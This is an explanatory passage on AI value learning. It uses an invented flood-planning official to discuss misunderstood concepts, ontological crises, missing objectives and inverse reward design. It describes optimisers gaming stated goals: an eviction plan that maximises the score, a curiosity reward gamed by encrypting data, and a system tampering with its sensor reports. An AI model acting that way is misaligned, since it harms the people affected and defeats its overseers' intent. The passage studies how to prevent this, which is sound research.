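The question about 1,000 years can't show which reading she holds, because both give the same answer. The question about the two towns is a contrasting case, in which the towns differ only in the feature she is misusing, the time since the last flood. It is harder to pass than a request for a definition, because someone who has memorised "1% a year" may still feel that the town with the older flood is due for another.

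To reteach the concept, the system could ask her to imagine a bag with 99 white balls and one red one. Each year somebody draws a ball and puts it back, and red means a flood. Twenty white balls in a row don't make red more likely next time. The system should then test her on something new, such as a fifty-year flood, in case she has only memorized the right answers about the hundred-year flood.

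### What people believe they understand

Health insurance provides good evidence about misread terms, because its terms have fixed definitions and people make expensive choices based on them. Loewenstein, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Consumers' Misunderstanding of Health Insurance*, surveyed a representative sample of 202 privately insured Americans. They asked whether people understood four terms, then asked them to pick the definition of each from a list:

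- The deductible is what the patient pays before the insurer starts to pay.
- A copay is a fixed fee for a service.
- Coinsurance is the patient's percentage share of a bill after the deductible.
- The out-of-pocket maximum limits what the patient can pay in a year.

More than 90% of survey respondents said they understood deductibles, copays and out-of-pocket maximums, and 57% said they understood coinsurance. But only 78% picked the right definition of a deductible, 34% picked the right one for coinsurance, and 14% got all four terms right. Of those who said they understood coinsurance, 41% picked a wrong definition. Asking teachers whether they understand a concept is therefore a weak test of whether they do.

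Loewenstein and colleagues then showed people a typical policy and asked what they would personally pay for a hospital stay that cost $100,000. Only 11% answered correctly. Under a hypothetical policy with a $1,000 deductible, 20% coinsurance and an out-of-pocket maximum of $3,000 that includes the deductible, the patient would pay $3,000. Someone who understood the first two terms but misunderstood the maximum would add 20% of the remaining $99,000 to the deductible and expect to pay $20,800. In another survey, KFF's *Assessing Americans' Familiarity With Health Insurance Terms and Concepts*, 72% of people could identify a deductible, but only 4% answered all ten questions correctly.

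In *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015) examined whether people also choose badly. They studied a large US firm whose employees could choose from 48 combinations of health plan features. One plan had a deductible $500 lower than an otherwise identical plan, but its premiums were $638 a year higher. Before tax, anyone who picked it would lose at least $138, however ill they became. Economists call such an option financially dominated. Of the 23,894 employees who insured only themselves, 55% picked a plan that was dominated even after tax relief on premiums.

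These plans help to separate mistakes from tastes, because neither beliefs about one's health nor an ordinary dislike of risk can justify choosing them. A value learner that assumed the choices were well informed would infer an extreme fear of medical bills. Bhargava and colleagues calculate that a preference for steady pay deductions over unexpected bills could explain the choices only if employees minded a dollar of medical bills 2.4 times as much as a dollar taken from their pay. The researchers can't rule this out but doubt that it explains many of the choices. Dominated plans are also common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms.

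Bhargava and colleagues looked for the cause in online experiments with hypothetical choices. Even when the menu had only four plans, which differed only in deductible and annual price, 66% of people picked a dominated one, so a complicated menu was not the main problem. In another experiment with 624 people, 71% couldn't identify the basic terms in a short story about somebody's insurance, and this strongly predicted bad choices.

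The researchers gave one group in that experiment no help and warned another that a poor choice could cost nearly $500 a year. A third group took a tutorial with a worked scenario, a quiz and a rule of thumb for comparing plans. Only the tutorial improved choices, especially for people who had understood little, but 30 to 40% of those who took it still chose badly.

The warning was true and relevant, but people who don't know how a deductible works can't use it to find the better plan. The tutorial's success is harder to interpret, because people can follow its rule, which was to compare the difference in deductibles with the difference in premiums, without understanding either. A choice where the rule didn't apply would have better tested whether they had learned the concept.

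Another solution is to change the options to fit what people already understand. In a second survey, of 413 people, Loewenstein and colleagues compared a traditional insurance policy with a simplified, copay-only policy they had designed with the insurer Humana. For the simplified policy, 43% of people correctly worked out the cost of a hospital stay, against 2.2% for the traditional one. But better understanding doesn't always change preferences much. When people chose between hypothetical treatments, the simplified policy raised the share who chose the cheaper option by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

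Simpler wording can also mislead. In Medical Xpress' *Consumers don't understand health insurance, research shows* (2013), Loewenstein warns that simplified information about a complex product can end up "smoothing over" real complexities. In the invented town, telling the official that the levee will make the town "safe" is easier than explaining probabilities, but it may leave her unaware that a bigger flood could still get over the levee.

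### A picture that leaves something out

People simplify because thinking takes effort. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) found that people solving mazes planned with a simplified picture of the maze that contained just enough to solve it. A model of this process helped predict which obstacles people were aware of and could recall. The simplified picture usually works well, but it can leave out something that matters.

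Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of somebody standing in a bike lane. She probably hasn't noticed what the lane is for, but an observer who assumes that she has might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of assumption when it works out how well each possible goal, R, explains a path. Much as Evans and colleagues do for false beliefs, Rane and colleagues add the person's own picture, T̃, as a second unknown:

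P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In their main case, a woman wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she can reach it only by cutting through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant instead. Suppose a system watches her on three days, in three parts of the city. On one day she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two she would have to cut through a building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she makes the choice that fits her goal and her picture 90% of the time, and that all four explanations start out equally likely. (These figures are invented.)

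| She prefers | She notices the shortcuts | Probability of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

A system that assumes she notices the shortcuts compares only 0.009 with 0.081, and assigns a 90% probability to her preferring the restaurant. A system that also considers that she may not notice them assigns the bakery a probability of (0.009 + 0.729) / 0.900 = 0.738 / 0.900, or 82%.

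Rane and colleagues tested the same idea in three grid mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and dark blue blocks, some of which contained light blue notches that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, so it reached pink in one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

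They also showed the paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in the three easier cases 98 or 99% gave the right answer. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four cases. Because the instructions told participants that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, the experiment shows that people can reason about a walker's simplified picture after a hint, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

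The paper gives a ceiling on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores the person's picture:

γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d,

where Rmax is the largest possible reward, d is the largest mismatch between the real and the pictured results of an action, and γ is the weight on later rewards, between 0 and 1. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the ceiling rises from 90 to 9,900 times Rmax × d. The actual loss may be far below it, but the potential loss is much greater when distant results matter, as they do in a 30-year flood plan.

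The flood planner could make the same error as the standard method. Suppose the town hall's map colours the whole riverside blue, although one raised street would stay dry. The official treats everything blue as impassable and sends the evacuation buses the long way round, over the hill. A system that assumes she distinguishes the raised street from the rest of the riverside might infer that she wants the buses to serve people on the hill. It could instead ask her which streets would stay dry in a flood. If she answers "none by the river", it could redraw the map with the raised street in another colour and ask her for the route again.

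The teacher may already have read a report that gives the height of that street, so sending it to her again might not help. But Rane and colleagues' model can't distinguish a fact she never had from one that her picture leaves out, because both appear as an error in T̃. Several of their examples, such as people who don't know they qualify for financial aid, look like missing knowledge. The researchers also built only one possible simplification into the model. If a person could keep or ignore each of 20 features, there would be more than a million possible pictures.

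### Agreeing on what value words mean

In a later position paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to align the concepts they use to understand the world before they can attempt to align values. The order may be less strict than that, since their earlier method infers the teacher's goal and the teacher's picture of the world together, from the same paths.

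Words for values need the same care as technical terms. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the meaning of a value as a function that scores how far each outcome promotes or demotes it. For a traveller, a trip's efficiency score might be the negative of its duration.

Suppose the official and the system agree that a flood plan should be fair, and agree on how much fairness matters. If she measures fairness by how equal the risk is between streets, and the system measures it by how equal the tax is between households, they could still rank the plans in opposite orders. The system can find this out by asking her to rank some plans by fairness alone, before asking what she would give up for a fairer one.

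### A concept that matches nothing

Sometimes the world contains nothing that fits the concept. Soares gives the example of programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label their training data by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. The system later adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every likely outcome scores the same. The system's actions then depend on the tiny remaining probability that the old theory was right.

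Ideally, the system would work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. Defining the goal entirely in terms of the system's sensor reports would avoid the crisis, since the reports keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and a system with such a goal might tamper with the reports.

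His alternative translates the goal from the old model to the new one:

1. For each state in the new model, assign probabilities to the old states that it might correspond to.
2. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Adjust both sets of probabilities until each model, by way of the translation, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.
4. Give each new state the average value of the old states that it might correspond to.

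The names of the states play no part in this. States correspond if they behave alike.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The right-hand end got a value of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

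The goal would have been harder to translate if the agent had wanted the third of the four places. De Blanc's figures would then give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the third. That makes sense if the goal was to stand one step from the right-hand end. But if the teacher chose the third place because a lamp hangs there, the translation may be wrong, and the error couldn't be detected from the model because it doesn't include the lamp.

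De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search found several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. Soares thinks a practical method will need new ideas, particularly about models that describe the world at several levels at once, since people rarely think about ordinary things as collections of atoms.

### What a learner can carry over

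When a teacher's concept turns out to be mistaken, the system can still learn from how she used it to make choices. Suppose the official has always insisted that the river keep its natural course. She has rejected concrete banks, approved banks planted with willows, and opposed dredging that would kill the fish. She then learns that the present channel is only a century old. If the system concluded that she has no objection to concrete, it would discard what her earlier choices showed about her preferences.

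To find out what she valued, the system can ask her to choose between plans that each satisfy only part of the concept. One plan keeps the artificial channel, with its trees and fish. Another returns the river to an older course, known from records, but runs it through a concrete pipe. If she prefers the trees and fish, the channel's history probably never mattered much to her, but if she prefers the older course, it did matter. If she finds the choice hard, the system has no basis for making it for her.

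Correcting a teacher's misunderstanding sometimes leaves no specific preference to keep. An official who misreads "hundred-year flood" might save money for the year when the next flood is "due", though every year has the same 1% chance of one. Her wish to have money ready for a flood is still sound, but it gives her no reason to prefer one year over another. In the insurance experiments, by contrast, people who thought they were in poor health chose more coverage even when it cost more than it could save them. A learner can keep these people's wish for protection while rejecting the plan they picked.

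This approach treats the teacher's concepts as partial models, which give clear preferences in familiar situations and may give none in strange ones. The official may have no complete definition of "safe" for a system to discover. If the system asks whether she really wants safety, she will say yes, and if it takes this answer as final, it might recommend moving everyone into a walled camp on the hill. It would learn more by asking whether she would want a town that never flooded if nobody enjoyed living there. Her answer may be a preference she has only just formed, so the system should be readier to revise it than one that has guided her choices for years, and should ask again with different cases.

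### When the teacher's concept was sound

The main danger in all these repairs is that the system will replace a teacher's sound concept with its own. Suppose half of the $40m damage from a flood in the invented town would be to uninsured houses. A planning system that learned from insurers' records may take "damage" to mean insured losses and count only $20m. It then calculates an expected loss of 0.26 × $20m = $5.2m and advises against the $6m levee. The official is right to want the levee, but to the system she appears to exaggerate the damage.

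Examples alone don't prevent this. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well until somebody tried new pictures. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, if every damaged house in the training data had insurance, the data can't show whether the official meant damage or insured damage.

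Soares suggests that a system should look for differences its examples don't cover and ask about them. The difficulty is knowing which to ask about first. He imagines a system that is learning to value human happiness and spends weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before asking whether the happy-looking things need brains.

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why this order comes easily to people. An ancient Roman could learn what someone meant by "horse" from a few gestures and some broken Latin, because he already had the category. He would need a long explanation to understand potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, although it is physically much simpler than a horse. The categories a machine already has may differ from both the Roman's and ours.

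Steiner also points out that the rule that best fits a teacher's examples is "whatever the teacher would give as an example", which includes her errors. Someone who shows a system only real strawberries suggests that plastic ones don't count, but a good plastic one might fool her into including it. Similarly, a system that learns to predict which photographs the official marks as damaged may ignore ruined foundations that she can't see but would count as damage if she knew about them.

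The system can decide whether to correct the teacher's concept or its own by asking whose usage she meant to follow. The official uses "hundred-year flood" to mean whatever the engineers mean, since she is relying on their warning, so she would accept their definition as a correction. She doesn't use "damage" to mean whatever insurers mean, and she would rightly reject a definition that excluded an uninsured family's ruined house. The same is true of "fair" and "natural". The system can point out that she uses such a word inconsistently, or that her use depends on a false belief about the river, but it has no authority to replace her definition with its own.

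Her agreement is weaker evidence if the system has shaped how she speaks. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, warns that people may drift from their own ideal values as they interact with AI systems, and recommends checking the values of both the people and the AI. After a year of reading reports that count only insured losses, the official may start to use "damage" that way herself, and her answers will then match the system's definition whenever it tests her. A record of how she sorted cases before she saw any reports would help reveal the change. The system can show her those earlier answers beside her new ones and ask which she stands by.

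## Adding strategies the teacher never imagined

Even a teacher who has the facts right and understands every term can choose only from the options she has thought of. The official in the invented town has compared the levee with doing nothing, and prefers the levee because it is worth $4.4m net. Her ranking of these two doesn't show where she would place a third option, which she has neither approved nor ruled out.

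A planning system can search much more widely than she did. Suppose it uses her stated goal of preventing flood damage at a reasonable cost, and scores each plan by the expected damage it prevents minus its cost. In this example, whose figures are also invented, the search finds two plans that score higher than the levee.

| Plan | Expected damage prevented | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the levee | $10.4m | $6m | $4.4m |
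| Restore the meadows upstream as a wetland | 80% of $10.4m = $8.3m | $3m | $5.3m |
| Evict everyone who lives by the river and clear the houses | $10.4m | $2m | $8.4m |

The official would probably welcome the wetland, like the person in Yudkowsky's example who would prefer to use three ropes and a teddy bear to get the banana. The wetland serves the goal she already has, and she can see why it is better once somebody describes it. Her preference for the levee was therefore misinformed, even though she had every figure right. She wouldn't want both, because once the wetland is in place, a $6m levee could prevent at most $2.1m in expected losses.

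The eviction plan has the highest score because a flood can't damage houses that the town has already cleared, but it would appal her. She never forbade it because she never imagined anyone would propose it. Her stated goal left out the objective that people should be able to stay in their homes. This omission did no harm while she was comparing plans that left everyone where they were.

### Why the highest score can belong to the worst plan

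Soares describes the problem of unforeseen maximums. The best plan people have imagined for a goal may be good, but they may have missed a plan that scores higher and is worthless or harmful. One of his examples is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to make machines curious and creative by rewarding them for finding hidden regularities in what they observe. Soares points out that a machine could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt very regular data and later reveal the key. The data would look random until the key exposed the regularities, so the machine would be rewarded without having discovered anything.

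Even simple programs find plans that people never imagined. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. A genetic algorithm varies designs and keeps the best ones. In a simulation with only the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

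Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that when a goal depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. In the invented town, the goal ignores how many people live by the river. Every house the town clears is one fewer for a flood to damage, so nothing in the goal stops the search at the ten most exposed houses.

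Forbidding the bad plan doesn't solve the problem. If the official forbids evictions, the system might find that cutting off the riverside's water supply would also empty the houses, at a cost of $2.5m and with a score of $7.9m. If she forbids that too, it might propose a ruinous tax on riverside homes. Soares argues that each prohibition rules out one way to get a high score without changing what the system is trying to maximise, so the system turns to the closest plan that is still allowed. To avoid this, the system needs to learn why the official objected.

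### How many of their own objectives people leave out

People often leave out important objectives, even when they are thinking hard about a decision of their own. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down.

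| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students choosing internships were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed about half of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

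Among the full-time MBA students, 71% missed at least one of their five most important objectives and 10% missed the most important one. For the executive students these figures were 79% and 35%. The executives ranked their objectives about a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves.

Some people might have ticked extra objectives on the master list to appear thorough. Bond and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the answers were anonymous and people rated the missed objectives highly. The list might still have persuaded some people that an objective mattered when it never had before. To check that the internship students were paying attention, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9. The method may also have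 made people's own lists look too complete; for example, one student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts.

Keeney found a similar pattern at Seagate, a maker of disc drives that was combining about a dozen acquired firms into a software company. He interviewed 12 executives about its objectives for about an hour each and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but each named only 14 on average, or 36%, and only one named more than half. The managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. Some of the gaps may reflect the executives' different jobs, but a system that learned the company's goals from just one of them would probably have missed most of the list.

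Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that these omissions lead to worse decisions. Omitting an objective may do no harm if all the options serve it equally well, as when the official compared the levee with doing nothing and both had the same effect on the homes. A system that searches for new options makes such omissions more dangerous, because it can find plans that serve the omitted objective very badly.

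### What happens to beliefs when options appear

Hearing about the wetland adds possibilities the official hadn't considered, which economists and philosophers call growing awareness. Bayesian learning, the usual theory, doesn't cover this because it assumes a person starts with a full set of possibilities and rules some out as evidence arrives.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for it. They define a state of the world as a complete description of what each available action would lead to. If the official can build the levee or do nothing, and the town can end up dry or flooded, there are four conceivable states. She thinks only two of them are possible:

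- The town stays dry whatever she does (74%).
- The town stays dry with the levee and floods without it (26%).

Suppose for simplicity that the wetland would either stop a flood completely or not affect it at all. Adding the wetland then raises the number of conceivable states from four to eight, since each old state splits in two. The 26% splits into 20.8% for a flood that the wetland would stop and 5.2% for one that it wouldn't. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the parts must add up to the original 26%. The levee therefore keeps its value of $4.4m, and the system can keep what it has learned about her view of the levee. The rule doesn't determine how the 26% divides, so she still needs evidence about wetlands.

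The other case is a result that nobody had conceived of. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. The probabilities of the old results all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose the official learns that the river could change course and leave the town, and she thinks this has a 5% chance. Her 74% and 26% become 70.3% and 24.7%, in the same ratio as before.

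Karni and Vierø also assume that the set of available actions doesn't affect how a person ranks gambles with known odds. A value learner makes a similar assumption when it adds an option to its model of the teacher without changing the values it attributes to her. The assumption seems reasonable for the wetland, but it doesn't help with the eviction, because the system's model of her values was already incomplete before the plan appeared.

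In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether learning about new possibilities can be as cautious as Bayesian learning, which changes only the beliefs that new information directly affects. According to Stockholm University's abstract for a talk on their joint work, they conclude that keeping the old ratios isn't right in general and that the arguments for it aren't compelling. They defend a more restricted principle.

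An invented example shows a problem with the rule. The official thinks a flood would start either at the bridge, on the east bank, or at the mill, on the west bank, and that the two are equally likely. She then learns of another weak spot on the west bank, the ferry landing, and now gives each place a one-third chance. The bridge and the mill are still equally likely, as the rule requires. But the west bank is now twice as likely as the east bank, although she used to think they were equally likely. She can't preserve both ratios unless she gives the ferry landing no chance, and the rule doesn't determine which one to preserve.

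Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He divides the change into two stages, in which a person first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to cover it. He argues that a theory of the first stage has to come before any rule for the second. For the official, this might mean deciding whether the ferry landing is a new danger or part of a danger on the west bank she had already allowed for.

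A value learner can reasonably start by assuming that the old ratios still hold, then check by asking. Suppose the official raises her estimate of the chance of a flood from 26% to 35% after hearing about the wetland. She may have reasoned that nobody would suggest a wetland unless the engineers were worried. The system should tell her whether that is true before it relies on her new answer.

### Reading a goal in the context where the teacher stated it

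An incomplete goal is still useful evidence if the system knows which situations the teacher had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her goal doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the goal literally may drive into lava. But a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the places Alice considered, so the omission is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

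Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a formula. It describes a goal as a list of weights, w, on features of what happens, such as money lost or homes lost. The person states the weights w̃ while thinking of the situations M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features that would result if a system followed w̃ in those situations. For each possible set of true weights w,

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

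P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w, and w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β measures how good the person is at choosing what to state. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every goal the person could have stated, so the formula compares the stated goal with the alternatives.

Suppose the hypothetical official could have told the system either "prevent damage at a reasonable cost" or "spend as little as possible". She had only two options in mind, the levee and doing nothing. The first instruction would have led to the levee and the second to doing nothing. She gave the first instruction. The system assigns equal probability to three accounts of what she wants, measures value in millions of dollars and sets β to 1.

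| What she might want | Levee's worth to her | Chance she would give this instruction | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to save money | 4.4 | e^4.4 / (e^4.4 + 1) = 0.99 | 42% |
| To save money and keep the river open, which is worth $5m to her | −0.6 | e^−0.6 / (e^−0.6 + 1) = 0.35 | 15% |
| To save money and keep residents in their homes, which is worth $50m to her | 4.4 | e^4.4 / (e^4.4 + 1) = 0.99 | 42% |

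Her instruction is evidence that she isn't strongly attached to the open river, because someone who was would probably have given the other instruction. It provides no evidence about how much she values the homes, since neither instruction would have emptied them. The system therefore has to take seriously that she may care about the homes a great deal, even though her instruction, taken literally, would give them a weight of zero.

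The system has to choose a plan without knowing which account is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that picking the plan with the best average score treats the average goal as certain. If the system thought there was only a 5% chance that the homes mattered, the eviction would score 8.4 − 0.05 × 50 = $5.9m on average and still beat the wetland. They instead have the system choose the plan whose worst score across the possible goals is highest. The table applies this rule to the three accounts, in millions of dollars.

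| Plan | Only money | Money and the open river | Money and homes | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levee | 4.4 | −0.6 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Wetland | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Eviction | 8.4 | 8.4 | −41.6 | −41.6 |

Under the cautious rule, the system picks the wetland, but a fourth account would change this. The official has never had to say what the meadows are worth to her. If she might value them at $6m as pasture, the wetland's worst score becomes −$0.7m. Every plan except doing nothing then has a negative worst score, so the system does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a cautious robot that avoids lava it has never seen would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with badly stated goals.

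The cautious rule also needs a point of comparison, because scores are meaningful only relative to one another. In the flood example, the system compares every plan with doing nothing, so it favours doing nothing whenever it is unsure. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing plans with what the robot would typically have encountered in the situations its designer considered. They warn that the right comparison probably depends on the case.

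"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps made of squares. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method drove into lava less often than robots that followed the stated goal literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, with one reading it as the target. The robots headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

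In a harder test, the robot had no label for lava. Each square was described by a list of 50 numbers, and the stated goal came from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The robot still avoided lava, because goals that would penalise lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training maps as well as the stated goal did. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot reasoned about it. A flood planner that sorted every effect of a plan into "damage" or "cost" could overlook the homes in the same way.

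These tests used simulated designers and simple goals that add up weighted features. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, whereas Bond and colleagues found systematic gaps. It works only if the possible goals include something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes, like the original method, that the designer knows the true goal implicitly. The students recognised half their objectives only when they saw them on a master list, which suggests that people may need a reminder of goals they know implicitly.

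Goals stated for different situations can fill some of the gaps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate goal for each of several environments, and that the system combine them as evidence about a single true goal. The invented official could state one goal for her own town and another for a village where the only affordable plans involve moving some houses. She would be much more likely to mention homes in the second case.

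### Finding what the teacher's examples never varied

The system may be able to find a missing objective before it finds a plan that violates that objective, by looking for ways plans can differ that the teacher's examples don't cover. Soares calls this an open problem. In the invented town, every plan the official has judged leaves the same number of people living by the river, so her judgements can't show how much she cares about that number.

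They can't show how she feels about the wind either, so the system should rank its questions by their value of information, as it does with missing facts. Suppose it is 95% sure that she doesn't mind whether the residents stay, and would otherwise choose the plan with the best average score. Without asking, it would choose the eviction, with an average of $5.9m. If it asks, it can choose the eviction when she doesn't mind and the wetland when she does:

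0.95 × $8.4m + 0.05 × $5.3m = $8.2m.

The question is worth about $2.3m, even to a system that badly misjudges her. Her answer about the wind couldn't change the plan, so asking about it is worth nothing.

This calculation still requires the system to suspect that the residents might matter. Soares suggests that a system with a good model of people may already have the information it needs to guess which features they care about, although getting it to use that information correctly is difficult. The system also can't ask about a feature missing from its model, such as the radio signals in Bird and Layzell's experiment. But it can notice that a plan differs sharply from everything the teacher has judged, as the robot did with unlabelled lava, and ask her about the whole plan.

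### Asking questions that bring out missing objectives

People can name more of their objectives with the right help. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36% said they had not thought enough and 49% said they had focused too narrowly.

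The researchers found signs of both problems in their earlier data. They sorted the objectives in each study into four categories and ranked each person's categories by the number of objectives in them. In one study, people listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If categories made no difference, the expected numbers would be 1.84 and 1.36. Part of this gap would arise by chance, since ranking categories by their counts puts those with high counts by chance first. But the gap fits what the students said about narrow thinking.

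Category headings helped people think of objectives they had missed. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They rated the added objectives almost as important as the first ones. A second attempt might have helped even without headings, so the researchers gave 158 MBA students only one attempt. Students with no help listed 9.2 objectives and those with headings listed 12.7. Students who saw four examples listed about 10.5 after an adjustment for the examples themselves, not clearly more than students with no help. People also listed more objectives when they were told that important ones were missing and challenged to add more.

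*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduces generative active task elicitation, in which a language model asks a person open-ended questions, infers what they want from the answers, and uses the result to make later decisions for them. Ordinary prompting leaves people to work out and describe their own preferences, which they often can't see clearly. Active learning asks them to judge examples that the system selects. In a free conversation, the model can follow up on an unexpected answer and raise considerations that neither the person nor a fixed set of examples would have covered. The paper reports that this approach overcomes many of the difficulties of prompts and examples.

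The experiments by Bond and colleagues suggest how such a conversation might go with the invented official:

1. Ask what she wants from a flood plan, and let her finish before making any suggestions.
2. Go through broad headings, such as money, safety, homes, the landscape and people outside the town.
3. Tell her that people usually miss important objectives at this stage, and ask for more.
4. Show her objectives that officials in other towns have named, and ask which of them matter to her.
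5. Describe an outcome that her list would allow but that she might hate, and ask what is wrong with it.

In the last step, the system uses its search for bad plans to find questions for the teacher. It might ask, "Would it matter to you if nobody lived by the river afterwards?" If she is horrified, it should ask why before recording a rule against evictions. She may object to forcing people out but be happy to buy houses from anyone who wants to leave. A ban on evictions alone would not cover the water-supply plan, which she would reject, or the voluntary purchases, which she might like.

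Asking the teacher whether she has a preference can also create it, especially in the fourth step. The system should therefore record which objectives she named unprompted and which she only agreed to. It should test the ones she only agreed to by offering her a choice where she has to give something up for them.

### When to show a new option and when to leave it unused

Showing the official a plan is much less risky than carrying it out. Suppose the system is 90% sure that she has no other use for the meadows, but there is a 10% chance that they are worth $10m to her. The wetland scores $0.9m more than the levee. If the system builds the wetland without asking, it gains on average

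0.9 × $0.9m + 0.1 × ($0.9m − $10m) = −$0.1m

compared with the levee. If it asks first and keeps to the levee when the meadows matter, it gains 0.9 × $0.9m = $0.8m. A short conversation costs far less than that.

The system should show her a new option if she could understand it, it might serve her own goals better than her current choice, and the likely gain justifies her time. It should point out any effect she has never had to judge. For the wetland, it should tell her that the meadows will be under water for part of the year, as well as giving her the score of $5.3m.

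The system should hold off on using an option when the option's advantage depends on an effect the teacher hasn't judged and there is no time to ask her. If the river is already rising and she can't be reached, the system should keep to measures whose effects resemble those of plans she has approved, even if an unfamiliar one scores higher. It should also hold off when she couldn't follow the explanation for a plan. Yudkowsky's higher standard for "do this" than for "don't do that" applies here, because wrongly rejecting a strange new plan usually leaves her with the plan she already had.

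The system doesn't need to show the teacher plans she has clearly ruled out. Once she has explained that nobody should be forced to leave, it can drop the eviction, the water-supply plan and the ruinous tax together. But if it hides every plan it expects her to dislike, it will sometimes be wrong, and she won't know to ask for a plan she has never seen. It should therefore keep a list she can read of the plans it left out, with a reason for each. If she asks for the voluntary purchases on that list, the system has misunderstood her objection.

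## Showing consequences the teacher did not foresee

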